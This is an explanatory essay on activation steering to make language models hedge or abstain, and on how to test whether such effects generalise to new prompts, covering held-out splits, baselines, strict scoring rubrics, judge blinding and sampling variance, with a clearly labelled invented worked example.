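# Testing whether steered hedging and abstention generalise to new prompts

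## Steering, hedging and abstention

Steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes internally, without retraining it or changing the prompt. Since about 2023, researchers have used it to shift a model's tone, sentiment, truthfulness and willingness to refuse. Some now use it to make models hedge, by expressing doubt, or abstain, by declining questions they cannot answer well. A model that states guesses as facts misleads people, so a way to control expressed doubt without retraining would be useful. Showing that such a control works on prompts not used to develop it is harder than producing a good before-and-after example.

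### Editing activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer reads a token's current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token and samples one. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) work mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token.

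The basic edit adds a fixed vector to the list at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

In the equation h′ = h + αv, h is the activation vector the model computed, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is what the later layers receive. In three dimensions, with h = (1, −0.5, 2), v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α = 5, h′ is (4, −0.5, 6). A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the edit restores the original behaviour.

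Methods differ in where they add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition, an early version, adds it at one token position, while its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, adds it at every position during generation. Itai and colleagues often got degenerate text when they edited early layers. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH* that stronger edits made models follow instructions less well under every steering method they tried.

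Adding one vector can only work if the model represents something like doubt as a direction in its activations. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations*, a conceptual overview of steering, that this need not hold everywhere, and that approximate linearity in enough places is sufficient. This modest assumption leaves open the possibility that a direction found on one kind of question may have little to do with doubt on another.

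### Where the vector comes from

Most of the work on hedging and abstention uses a difference of means. The researcher collects prompts that should bring out the behaviour and prompts that should not, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean of h over the first set − mean of h over the second set

Any other difference between the two sets also ends up in v, for example if the unanswerable questions are longer than the answerable ones or come from another website. Itai and colleagues therefore build matched pairs. They pair "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", which is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, with "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" They compute each vector from 64 such pairs, and it has a larger effect on abstention than a vector computed from two unrelated datasets. Activation Addition subtracts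 a single prompt from another, so every incidental difference between those two prompts stays in the vector.

Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature in the dictionary, called a latent, has a decoder direction, which is the vector it contributes to the sum when it is active. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) treats these directions as candidate steering vectors. Training the dictionary requires no labelled examples, but someone still has to choose a latent, such as one that responds to names the model does not recognise. This choice is not easy. When Wu and colleagues chose the latent that best detected a concept in labelled text, it steered slightly worse than the one they had started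 with.

The researcher can also skip the averaging and optimise v directly, by writing out the responses the model ought to give and adjusting v by gradient descent until the steered model assigns them higher probability. This method targets the behaviour directly, but with few examples v can just as easily fit their wording.

Wu and colleagues compared all three routes on 500 concepts and two Gemma models. A language model scored each output from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Difference of means averaged 0.239, SAE latents 0.165 and a vector found by plain optimisation 0.026. A hybrid that learns to detect the concept and steer towards it at the same time reached 0.543, and asking for the concept in the prompt reached 0.894. The concepts came from SAE labels and many were topics or kinds of word, so the ranking may not hold when the concept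 is doubt. The results still suggest that anyone who steers a model to hedge should compare the effect with that of the instruction "say so if you are unsure".

### Hedging, abstention and refusal

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, use the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" to illustrate expressed doubt. A model could respond to it in four ways:

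| Behaviour | Response |
|---|---|
| Confident answer | "Bournemouth." |
| Hedging | "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth." |
| Abstention | "I don't know which city is 29th." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that request." |

The hedged response still names a city, so someone can mark it right or wrong, whereas an abstention gives no answer to mark. A refusal also withholds an answer, but it does so because the request is supposedly harmful or disallowed, which is a mistake here. Searching for phrases such as "I can't" will not reliably distinguish abstention from refusal, since "I can't tell from what you've given me" is an abstention.

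Hedging comes in degrees and, at its heaviest, approaches abstention. Ji and colleagues define expressed uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a judge (a language model that labels responses) to rate hedging from 1 to 5, where 5 means the response has so many caveats that its position is hard to find.

Researchers disagree about whether hedging counts as abstention. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) use "abstention" for the whole spectrum, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals of harmful requests. They sort the reasons for abstaining into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of over 35,000 questions, excludes refusals on policy or safety grounds but counts "communicating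 uncertainty or caveats" as abstention. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which covers questions about physics in videos, instructs its judge to count a response that hedges and then commits as an answer. For steering, the narrower definition, which excludes hedged answers, is safer because a vector may change how a model phrases its answers without changing whether it gives them.

### Rates and calibration

Itai and colleagues score abstention with two numbers. The abstention rate is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. The over-abstention rate is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. (Wen and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all questions, which depends on the mix in the test set.)

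A model that replies "I don't know" to 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions has a perfect abstention rate of 100% on the unanswerable ones, but it is useless because its over-abstention rate on the answerable ones is also 100%. If a steering vector raises abstention from 40% to 80% and over-abstention from 5% to 45%, both rise by 40 points, which gives no sign that the model has got better at telling the two kinds of question apart. If over-abstention rose only from 5% to 10%, the vector would have increased abstention mainly on the unanswerable questions.

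Kirichenko and colleagues focus on the abstention rate, which they call recall, because the models they tested seldom abstained needlessly. This focus is reasonable for unedited models but unsuitable for steered ones, because steering can directly increase needless abstention.

Labelling questions "answerable" also causes a problem, because a small model may not know the answer to a question that has one, such as a question about a real novel. "I don't know" is then the honest reply, but the over-abstention rate counts it as an error. Wen and colleagues give a formula for recall that partly fixes this by treating the answerable questions a model gets wrong as questions on which it should have abstained. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) grades every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under this scheme, the ideal model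 answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those on which it is not confident.

Hedging needs a different measure, calibration, which is how closely the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 30% confidence, about 30% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) adopts as its main metric. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. To apply this to words, one must first convert phrases into probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does so with survey data on how people read 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". The conversion is rough because readers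 vary a good deal in what they take "probably" to mean.

Models tend to express uncertainty poorly before any steering. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models' hedging is poorly calibrated unless a prompt or extra training improves it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports high confidence scores for wrong answers in models from several families.

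Steering can improve a model's calibration without helping a listener tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right but sounds 95% sure of every answer, a gap of 35 points between confidence and accuracy. Steering then makes it say "maybe" every time, which a listener reads as about 50% sure. The gap shrinks to 10 points, but the listener still can't tell which answers to distrust because they are all hedged in the same way.

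### What "it generalises" can mean

Suppose a researcher tunes a vector on the question "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" (Itai and colleagues use the title as an invented one) until the model says it does not know. The claim that the effect generalises could then mean any of these:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The sample | The same question, with a new random draw of the response |
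| The wording | "Name the author of the novel *Starlight Reverie*." |
| The question, within the same form | "Who wrote the novel …?", with another invented title |
| The topic | A question about the mayor of an invented town |
| The reason for uncertainty | "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" |
| The answer format | The original question with four authors to choose from |
| The model | The same procedure on another model |

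Each row is a separate claim, and success on one does not guarantee success on the rows above it. For example, a vector could generalise to ambiguous questions and still fail on multiple choice. The last row is a different kind of claim, because a vector is a list of coordinates in one model's activations and generally has no meaning in another's, though the method for making the vector might transfer.

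Ostermann and colleagues distinguish reliability (stable behaviour over repeated trials and varied inputs within a domain) from generalisation to settings that were not used to fit the method. They judge from the literature that difference-of-means steering has commonly proved reliable, but that the evidence on generalisation is mixed. They call these ratings indicative, and the ratings cover steering for all purposes, not only hedging and abstention.

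A single study usually covers a few of the possible checks. Itai and colleagues sample each response three times and repeat the work on a second model. For each reason for abstaining, they test on 128 pairs that they did not use to compute the steering vectors. But they built these pairs in the same way as those used to compute the vectors, and they state that other kinds of data remain untested.

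There is no strong reason to assume that abstention generalises well. Wen and colleagues describe a dispute over fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it on many examples of when to abstain. One group argued that a model learns abstention as a general skill, while another found that the training did not carry over well to new domains and models.

### Tuning on a few prompts

Steering results depend on choices researchers make after looking at outputs. Itai and colleagues tried ten strengths at every layer of Qwen3-4B except the last, about 350 combinations per vector. They then highlighted the strength with the largest effect that still left the text mostly intact and, for their curves, the layer where the rates changed most. They appear to have made these choices using the same test pairs they report results on. With 128 pairs and results shown across layers, this probably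 inflates the peak more than it creates the effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also searches over layers and strengths, and for SAEs it records the best-performing latent from a batch of candidates.

With only a handful of prompts, the same search can appear to find an effect where none exists. If a steering vector has no effect and the model hedges on 20% of responses, the chance that a given setting yields at least four hedged responses on five prompts is about 0.7%. Over 350 independent settings, the chance that at least one does so is about 90%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring layers behave alike, but the researcher would still have a fair chance of finding a setting that seems to raise hedging from 20% to 80%, and on new prompts the rate would fall back to about 20%.

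Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength on half of their instructions and scored it on the other half, so that the reported score did not come from the prompts used to choose the strength. They had ten instructions per concept, so each choice was based on only five.

The scoring rule is the same kind of choice, and is easier to overlook. A steering vector might put "I'm not entirely sure, but" in front of every answer. A search for phrases of doubt would then show a large gain in abstention, and a judge using the broad definition in *AbstentionBench* might find one too, but the score under the rule in *TRAPSBench* would not change. A researcher who reads the steered outputs before choosing a rule can end up with one that fits those outputs but few others.

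## How to test whether the behaviour generalises

The main requirement for a fair test is that the researcher chooses the vector, layer, strength and scoring rule before looking at how the model responds to new prompts. Any prompt that influenced one of these choices is a tuning prompt, and the rest are held-out prompts. A question that somebody glanced at while deciding between layers 18 and 20 is a tuning prompt, even if it wasn't used to compute the vector.

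The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Freeze the vector, the layer, the token positions, the strength and the rubric.
2. Draw held-out prompts at each level of generalisation that the final claim will cover.
3. Include answerable questions, on which extra hedging or abstention would be a fault.
4. Run the same prompts unsteered, with random vectors of equal length, and with a plain instruction in place of steering.
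5. Sample several responses per prompt in every condition.
6. Label the responses with a judge that has no information about the condition, and check a share of its labels against human ones.
7. Report the result for every prompt as well as the average.

Choosing the steering strength on the same prompts used to measure its effect can bias a test of generalisation. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning baselines, on two Gemma models. For each method, they chose the strength with the highest average score on their English prompts, then kept it for tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They acknowledge that using the whole English set to choose the strength may have inflated the English scores. The scores in the other languages don't have this problem, because those prompts weren't used to choose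 the strength. But the paper measures generalisation by dividing the average improvement in the other four languages by the improvement in English, so if the English improvement is inflated, the ratio understates how well the effect carries over. Splitting the English prompts in two, as Wu and colleagues did with their instructions, would have avoided this.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter procedure in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, where they steered models' judgements of whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. They fixed the steering direction, layer, position and strength before the main tests and did not change them in response to the results.

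### Drawing the held-out prompts

Each kind of change needs its own held-out set: new wordings, new questions of the same form, new topics, new reasons for uncertainty and new answer formats. Each set also needs its own result, because an average across them can hide complete failure on one. New invented titles are enough to test the claim that a vector makes a model hedge about invented novels, but a claim about unanswerable questions in general needs questions that are unanswerable for several different reasons, including some unrelated to invented names.

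Held-out prompts can also overlap with tuning prompts in ways that are hard to see. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found this in GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by refilling the names and numbers in templates. Qiu first divided the templates into a pilot set and a held-out set within each difficulty level, so that no template appeared in both. But templates at different levels came from the same original questions. Of the roughly 35 original questions in the pilot set, between 28 and 37, depending on the split, also appeared in the held-out set at another level. Qiu then split by original question instead, and the main estimates hardly changed. But Qiu was only estimating how much scores vary. Overlap is more likely to inflate the test score of a steering vector that was computed from one version of a question and tested on another.

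The safe rule is to keep prompts that have something in common on the same side of the split. Gao and colleagues did this for all items that shared a setting and a behaviour. Questions about invented novels might share a sentence pattern, a source website or the language model that wrote them.

The answerable questions need the same care. If all the unanswerable questions are about novels and all the answerable ones are about chemistry, a vector that makes the model hedge about novels will look as if it responds to answerability. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) ran a similar test for refusal, steering Llama-3.1-8B on 120 prompts where refusal was relevant and 100 where it was not. One of its vectors raised the refusal score from 0.46 to 1.66 on the first set and from 0.08 to 0.28 on the second. Most of the effect was on the relevant prompts, and the second set was needed to measure the effect on the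 others.

### Baselines

The effect of steering is the difference in behaviour between the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts. Most models already hedge on some questions, so a steered hedging rate of 30% means little without the unsteered rate. Using the same prompts also removes the noise caused by some prompts leading to more hedging than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing any two models this way, by taking the difference on each question and averaging the differences.

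Random vectors test whether the direction of the edit matters or only its size. A large enough edit in any direction can make a model ramble or qualify its answers in ways that resemble doubt. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, edited the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to change how often it replied to a request with a clarifying question. Removing a difference-of-means direction reduced these replies from 21 to 9 across 50 test prompts. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses but only reduced the clarifying questions to 19.

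When Jalal-Kamali added the vector instead of removing it, the rate rose from 40% to 86% at the greatest strength. The paper reports no random-vector control for this half of the experiment. Such a control matters most for large additions, and the largest one here was about as long as a typical activation at that layer (12, against a median of 12.1).

A single random vector may happen to help or hurt, so it is better to use several. Gao and colleagues average the effects of five and subtract the result. Yang and colleagues instead shuffle the labels on the training examples and compute a difference of means as usual. The shuffled-label vector is probably the more demanding control if it is rescaled to the length of the real one, because it points in a direction along which the model's activations naturally vary, whereas a random vector mostly does not.

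The test includes a plain instruction because it is the obvious alternative to steering. Yang and colleagues found that no activation-steering method produced the target concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without also doing more damage elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt raised abstention on their benchmark, although they doubt that it improves the model's reasoning about uncertainty.

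Adding the instruction "say so if you are unsure" to the held-out prompts also helps to show whether they are usable. If neither the instruction nor steering changes the responses, the model may be confident about those questions, rightly or wrongly, so the failure of steering on them is weaker evidence that the vector doesn't generalise.

### What a strict rubric has to decide

A strict rubric is a scoring rule, fixed in advance, that counts a response only if the whole response shows the behaviour. A matching phrase is not enough. The difficult cases are mostly predictable, so the researcher can settle them beforehand. These responses answer the question about the author of the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*:

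| Response | Difficulty | Hedging? | Abstention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna Bell wrote it, possibly in 1998." | Hedge word beside a firm answer | No | No |
| "I sometimes make mistakes. The author is Anna Bell." | General disclaimer, then an answer | No | No |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it was Anna Bell." | Doubt about the answer itself | Yes | No |
| "I don't know. It's Anna Bell's prize-winning debut." | Disclaimer that the next sentence contradicts | No | No |
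| "I know of no novel with that title." | Doubt about the question | No | Yes |
| "Perhaps the the author unsure perhaps" | Gibberish | No | No |

Gibberish counts as neither hedging nor abstention. Any other response counts as hedging if it expresses doubt about the answer to the question and does not later withdraw that doubt, and as abstention if no part of it offers an answer. Other rules are defensible. For example, the fifth response could have its own label, because denying that the novel exists is a firmer claim than "I don't know".

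*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for abstention in systems that look up documents, does separate abstention from denial of the premise, but people found the distinction hard to apply. Three annotators labelled 70 responses as abstention, denial of the premise or attempted answer. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was 0.57. Most disagreements concerned responses that began with the abstention sentence requested in the prompt and then denied the premise. Merging the abstention and denial labels raised agreement to 0.67. Little can be concluded from a steering effect that appears only when the labels are separate, because people can't apply them consistently. Reporting the merged result as well shows whether the effect depends on that distinction.

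Reading outputs before writing the rubric is fine as long as the outputs come from tuning prompts, because nobody foresees every case. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark on when AI agents should decline to act, the researchers revised their rubric after their judge overlooked partial abstention, in which an agent blocks the problematic step but completes the safe ones. Jalal-Kamali derived rubrics from 20 items per category, froze them, and later repeated the analysis on only the 80 items per category not used to write them. No rate moved by more than 4.2 points. Of 330 comparisons between models, 112 were statistically significant both times, 12 lost significance with the smaller sample, and none gained it.

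Gibberish needs its own label because strong steering produces a lot of it. *PIVOT* (2026), on steering AI tutors, reports that the target behaviour peaks at moderate strengths, while relevance and fluency drop sharply when steering is too strong. New prompts can make this worse. Yang and colleagues found that the target concept often survived the change of language while relevance and fluency declined. Wu and colleagues handle this by taking the harmonic mean of their scores for concept, relevance and fluency. The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero, so a response that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0 instead of the 1.33 an ordinary average would give.

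In a hedging test, gibberish should count as a failure and stay in the denominator, because excluding it hides the damage steering did and raises the hedging rate. Suppose that, of 20 steered responses, 6 are proper hedges, 8 are gibberish and 6 are firm answers. The hedging rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%. If the researcher discards the gibberish, the rate becomes 6 out of 12, or 50%.

### Blinding and checking the judge

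A judge prompt needs only the question, the response and the rubric. It can leave out whether the model was steered, the steering strength and the result the researcher expects. Kirichenko and colleagues also give their judge the reference answers and a label stating whether the question calls for abstention, with a warning that both may be noisy. With this information, a judge could classify borderline responses as abstentions when the question is unanswerable and as answers otherwise, which would overstate how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of question.

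Jalal-Kamali measured how much such information can matter. In the main part of the study, which did not involve activations, six models received ordinary requests with and without a written instruction that pushed the response in some direction, such as "be excessively cheerful" in a message to a grieving friend. The same six models then judged all the responses, using a prompt that described what each item was meant to test. As a check, Jalal-Kamali drew 216 responses and had the judges label each one twice more, once with the original prompt and once without the description.

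With the original prompt, 96.3% of the labels stayed the same and about 8 changed, which reflects the judges' ordinary inconsistency. Without the description, 86.6% stayed the same and about 29 changed. The gap of 9.7 points (95% interval 5.5 to 14.4) is the description's influence. The gap was 5.6 points on the rubric for revealing reasoning and 16.7 on the rubric with the finest distinctions, which separated several ways of leaving ethics out of an answer.

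No person labelled the responses in this check, so it isn't clear whether the description misled the judges or helped them understand the items. Even without the description, the judges were only partly blind, because their prompt still named the condition. Since the steering used written instructions, the result is evidence about judges, not about edited activations. It is still a reason to worry about hedging rubrics, which depend on fine distinctions of this kind.

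Labels and examples in a judge's prompt can also bias its verdicts. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a label naming the judge itself as the author commonly raised its scores, and a label naming another model lowered them, regardless of who wrote the text. A label such as "steered" might well have a similar effect, though the study did not test that. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples skewed towards acceptance inflated a judge's verdicts on answers about videos, but examples equally skewed towards rejection did not deflate them. A rubric with five examples of hedging and one firm answer could therefore inflate the measured hedging rate.

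Human checks show how far to trust the labels and in which direction they err:

- In *AgentAbstain*, the judge disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 responses, and all four were abstentions that only the judge saw.
- In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), judge and human agreed on 84% of labels. Of the 16 disagreements, 10 were abstentions that only the judge saw.
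- Kirichenko and colleagues' judge, a small Llama model, was right on 88% of a human-labelled test set. Of the responses it called abstentions, 86% were, and it found 83% of the real ones. GPT-4o was more conservative as a judge, at 96% and 77%.

Kirichenko and colleagues used half of their 300 labelled responses to improve the judge and held out the other half to score it.

A judge that agrees closely with human labels on ordinary text may agree less on steered text, where phrases of doubt appear in unexpected places. Suppose a model abstains on 20% of questions with or without steering, and the judge catches every real abstention. If the judge also mislabels 2% of the other responses as abstentions in the unsteered condition, the measured rate is 21.6%. If stray expressions of doubt raise that error to 12% under steering, the measured rate is 29.6%. The judge's errors alone produce this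 apparent 8-point effect. People should therefore check responses from every condition, without knowing which condition each response came from. Gao and colleagues did this for 180 of the 918 free-text responses in their study, with two blinded annotators and a third person to settle disagreements.

### More prompts or more samples

The sampling seed is the random number that fixes which response the model draws. With P prompts and S seeds, so that each prompt gets S steered and S unsteered responses, the uncertainty in the average effect is:

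variance of the mean effect = σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(seed)/(P·S)

The true effect on a prompt is how much steering changes the model's probability of hedging. σ²(prompt) is the variance of that effect across prompts. Each response scores 1 if it hedges and 0 otherwise, and σ²(seed) is the variance, on a single prompt, of the difference in score between one steered and one unsteered response. Averaging S pairs of responses per prompt divides σ²(seed) by S, and averaging over P independent prompts then divides both variances by P.

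S appears only in the second term. However large S becomes, the first term stays where it was. Suppose the true effects vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, so that σ²(prompt) is 0.04, and the model hedges on about a fifth of responses in both conditions, so that σ²(seed) is about 0.32 (twice 0.2 × 0.8). The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then:

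| Prompts | Samples per prompt and condition | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 200 | 7.2 |
| 8 | Unlimited | 7.1 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.7 |
| 160 | 1 | 4.7 |

Spreading the original 160 responses per condition over 32 prompts instead of eight improves the test a good deal. It requires no extra generation, though someone has to find or write the additional prompts. Generating ten times as many responses to the same eight prompts barely helps.

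Miller derives the same formula for benchmark scores and gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third and answering it six times cuts it by five ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured both terms by running 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, because about 80% of the time a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. They used a low temperature, which makes a model's responses less varied, and they note that repetition might help more at higher temperatures.

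There is a serious argument for taking more samples per question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that these calculations concern one model's score, whereas most experiments compare two models. When both models answer the same questions, much of the variation between questions cancels out, and in Wang's data most of the remaining noise usually came from sampling. In one comparison of two training runs from the same starting point, the standard error due to sampling was about six times that due to the choice of questions. Steered and unsteered versions of a model have the same weights, so this could also apply to them.

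Whether extra samples per prompt are worth having depends on how evenly steering works across prompts. If the vector adds about 10 points of hedging to every prompt, σ²(prompt) is small and extra samples are useful. If it adds 80 points to one prompt and nothing to the rest, σ²(prompt) is large, and a test of generalisation has to catch this case. Two or three samples per prompt are enough for a rough estimate of both terms, and Zhou and colleagues recommend the same number for a pilot.

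Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, does not solve the problem, because a researcher with eight prompts still has only eight observations. It removes the sampling noise but can exaggerate the differences between prompts. A 55% chance of hedging becomes 100%, and a 45% chance becomes zero. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

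The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, which they aren't if many share a template. In Qiu's measurements on the maths templates, a small maths model's accuracy on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. A steering vector's effect might depend less on the template than accuracy does. Still, a researcher who uses ten titles in each of ten sentence patterns should not count them as 100 independent prompts, and should average within each pattern before computing the uncertainty.

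Finally, the formula treats the vector as fixed, although computing it from a different random choice of examples (the extraction seed) would produce a somewhat different vector.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A researcher tunes a vector on one prompt, freezes everything, and then tests eight prompts, the tuning prompt and seven held-out ones, with 20 samples per prompt in each condition. The table gives the number of hedged responses:

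| Prompt | Unsteered | Steered | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning prompt | 2/20 | 18/20 | +80 |
| Held-out 1 | 4/20 | 6/20 | +10 |
| Held-out 2 | 4/20 | 5/20 | +5 |
| Held-out 3 | 4/20 | 4/20 | 0 |
| Held-out 4 | 4/20 | 4/20 | 0 |
| Held-out 5 | 4/20 | 3/20 | −5 |
| Held-out 6 | 4/20 | 5/20 | +5 |
| Held-out 7 | 4/20 | 3/20 | −5 |
| All eight | 30/160 | 48/160 | +11.25 |

The quickest analysis pools all the samples. Hedging rises from 30 of 160 responses (18.75%) to 48 of 160 (30%). A standard test for two proportions gives z ≈ 2.3 and a p-value of about 0.02, so the researcher could report that steering significantly increased hedging across eight prompts.

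That test treats the 160 responses in each condition as independent, although each prompt produced 20 of them. Miller warns against this kind of pooling, and Zhou and colleagues found that it made their intervals about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems. Calculating one change per prompt gives eight changes, with the same mean of 11.25 points and a standard deviation of 28.3. The standard error is 28.3/√8, or about 10 points, so t ≈ 1.1 on 7 degrees of freedom and p ≈ 0.3. The effect varies so much between prompts that these results provide little evidence of a general effect.

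The mean change of 11.25 points is misleading because the tuning prompt contributes 80 of the 90 points in the sum. Without it, the mean change is +1.4 points. The other seven changes have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, which gives a 95% t-interval of about −3.7 to +6.6.

Even this interval is too narrow. With 20 samples per condition and a hedging rate of 20%, sampling noise alone would give each change a standard deviation of about 12.6 points, more than twice the one in the table. The seven held-out results happen to lie unusually close together. Using 12.6 instead gives an interval of roughly −8 to +11. This is a general risk with few prompts, because a handful of values gives a poor estimate of their spread. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred questions.

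The wider interval is consistent with an average effect of perhaps 10 points, but not with one close to 80 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average effect of 10 points, the researcher would need a little over 20 held-out prompts with 20 samples each, assuming the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts.

Now the researcher applies a strict rubric. Of the 18 steered hedges on the tuning prompt, 8 fail. Five contain "I'm not certain" followed by confident detail about the author's life, and three are gibberish. Steering now raises hedging on the tuning prompt from 2/20 to 10/20, so its effect there falls from 80 percentage points to 40. If every other hedge in the table passes, the pooled comparison becomes 30/160 against 40/160, with z ≈ 1.4. The rubric alone removes the significant result, even under the pooled analysis, which was already too generous.

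### When the effect is real but narrow

An effect on a single prompt is still an effect, even if nothing happened on seven other prompts. A change from 2/20 to 18/20 is far larger than sampling noise would produce. If the setting was the best of 350 combinations of layer and strength, the researcher has to correct for the search, but the p-value stays below 0.001 even when multiplied by 350. The evidence is weaker under the strict rubric, where the change from 2/20 to 10/20 has a p-value of about 0.01 and would not be significant after the same correction. The researcher could easily settle whether the effect on the tuning prompt is real by drawing fresh samples on it at the frozen setting, which would need no correction.

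If the effect holds up, the researcher can claim that this vector, at this layer and strength, makes this model hedge on this question. That is useful for showing that an edit to the activations can produce expressed doubt, and the researcher can then investigate whether the effect depends on the invented title or on the word "novel". It doesn't support the claim that the vector makes the model hedge when it is unsure, which also covers prompts the researcher has not chosen. A user of the steered model would bring prompts like the seven held-out ones, on which the model hedged in 28 of 140 responses without steering and 30 of 140 with it.

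## A direction for expressed uncertainty

Ji and colleagues provide the clearest published case of steering a model to hedge. They found a direction in the activations of several models that raises or lowers expressed doubt, and used it to make the models sound less sure of answers that were likely to be wrong. On short factual questions, they report an average relative reduction of 29.6% in confident hallucinations, which are false answers given without any sign of doubt.

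### Scoring expressed doubt

The paper's term for expressed doubt is verbal uncertainty. To measure it, the researchers sample several answers to a question and ask a judge, Llama-3.1-70B, to give each answer a decisiveness score from 0 to 1. Verbal uncertainty is one minus decisiveness, averaged over the answers. The judge's prompt contains four scored examples, all about the episode of a television series in which a character becomes a profiler:

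| Answer | Decisiveness | Verbal uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" it was season 6, episode 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "Not really sure", but it "may be" season 6, episode 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Season 6, either the first or second episode | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I don't know which episode you're referring to" | 0.0 | 1.0 |

This scale treats abstention as the most extreme form of hedging, so an average of 0.6 could come from a model that hedges heavily on every question or from one that abstains on half and says "I think" on the rest.

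The rubric isn't strict in the sense used here. It directs special attention to hedging words and has no rule for gibberish or for a disclaimer followed by a firm answer. However, the judge receives only the question and the answer, so it has no direct information about whether the model was steered. To check the judge, four of the paper's authors rated 50 of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to quiz questions. In the conference version, Ji and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average human rating, and 0.73 between the human raters. The agreement is good, but they do not describe any of the 50 answers as steered.

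### Computing the direction

The questions come from three datasets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), NQ-Open (questions answerable from Wikipedia) and PopQA (questions generated from a database of facts about named people and things). The researchers sampled 10,000 training questions from each. They told the model to answer in one sentence and to hedge if it was uncertain, then ranked the questions by verbal uncertainty and took those at the top and bottom.

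At each layer, the steering vector is the difference between the mean activations for the uncertain and the certain questions, taken at the last token of the question. The researchers rescale each vector to length one and call the result the verbal uncertainty feature. To steer the model, they add it at every token in roughly the second half of the layers (15 to 31 in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance).

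For the main experiments, a question counted as certain if its verbal uncertainty was at most 0.05 and as uncertain if it was at least 0.9. Even the heavily hedged example in the judge's prompt reaches only 0.4, so a question can average 0.9 only if nearly all the answers to it are abstentions. The vector may therefore represent abstaining as much as hedging. The two sets also contain different questions, unlike the matched pairs that Itai and colleagues used for abstention, so the vector may also reflect other differences between obscure and easy questions.

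An example in the paper shows how the behaviour changes with steering strength. When asked which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East, the model originally gave the correct answer, the Harlem River. At a strength of 0.70, it wrote that it was "not certain about the third river" and then listed all three. At 1.4, it said it could not verify the name. The response at 0.70 is hard to grade under a strict rubric because the model first expresses doubt and then states the answer as fact.

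Adding the vector raised average verbal uncertainty on all three datasets in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The effect was smaller in Qwen than in the other two models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's larger activations, which a vector of length one changes proportionally less.

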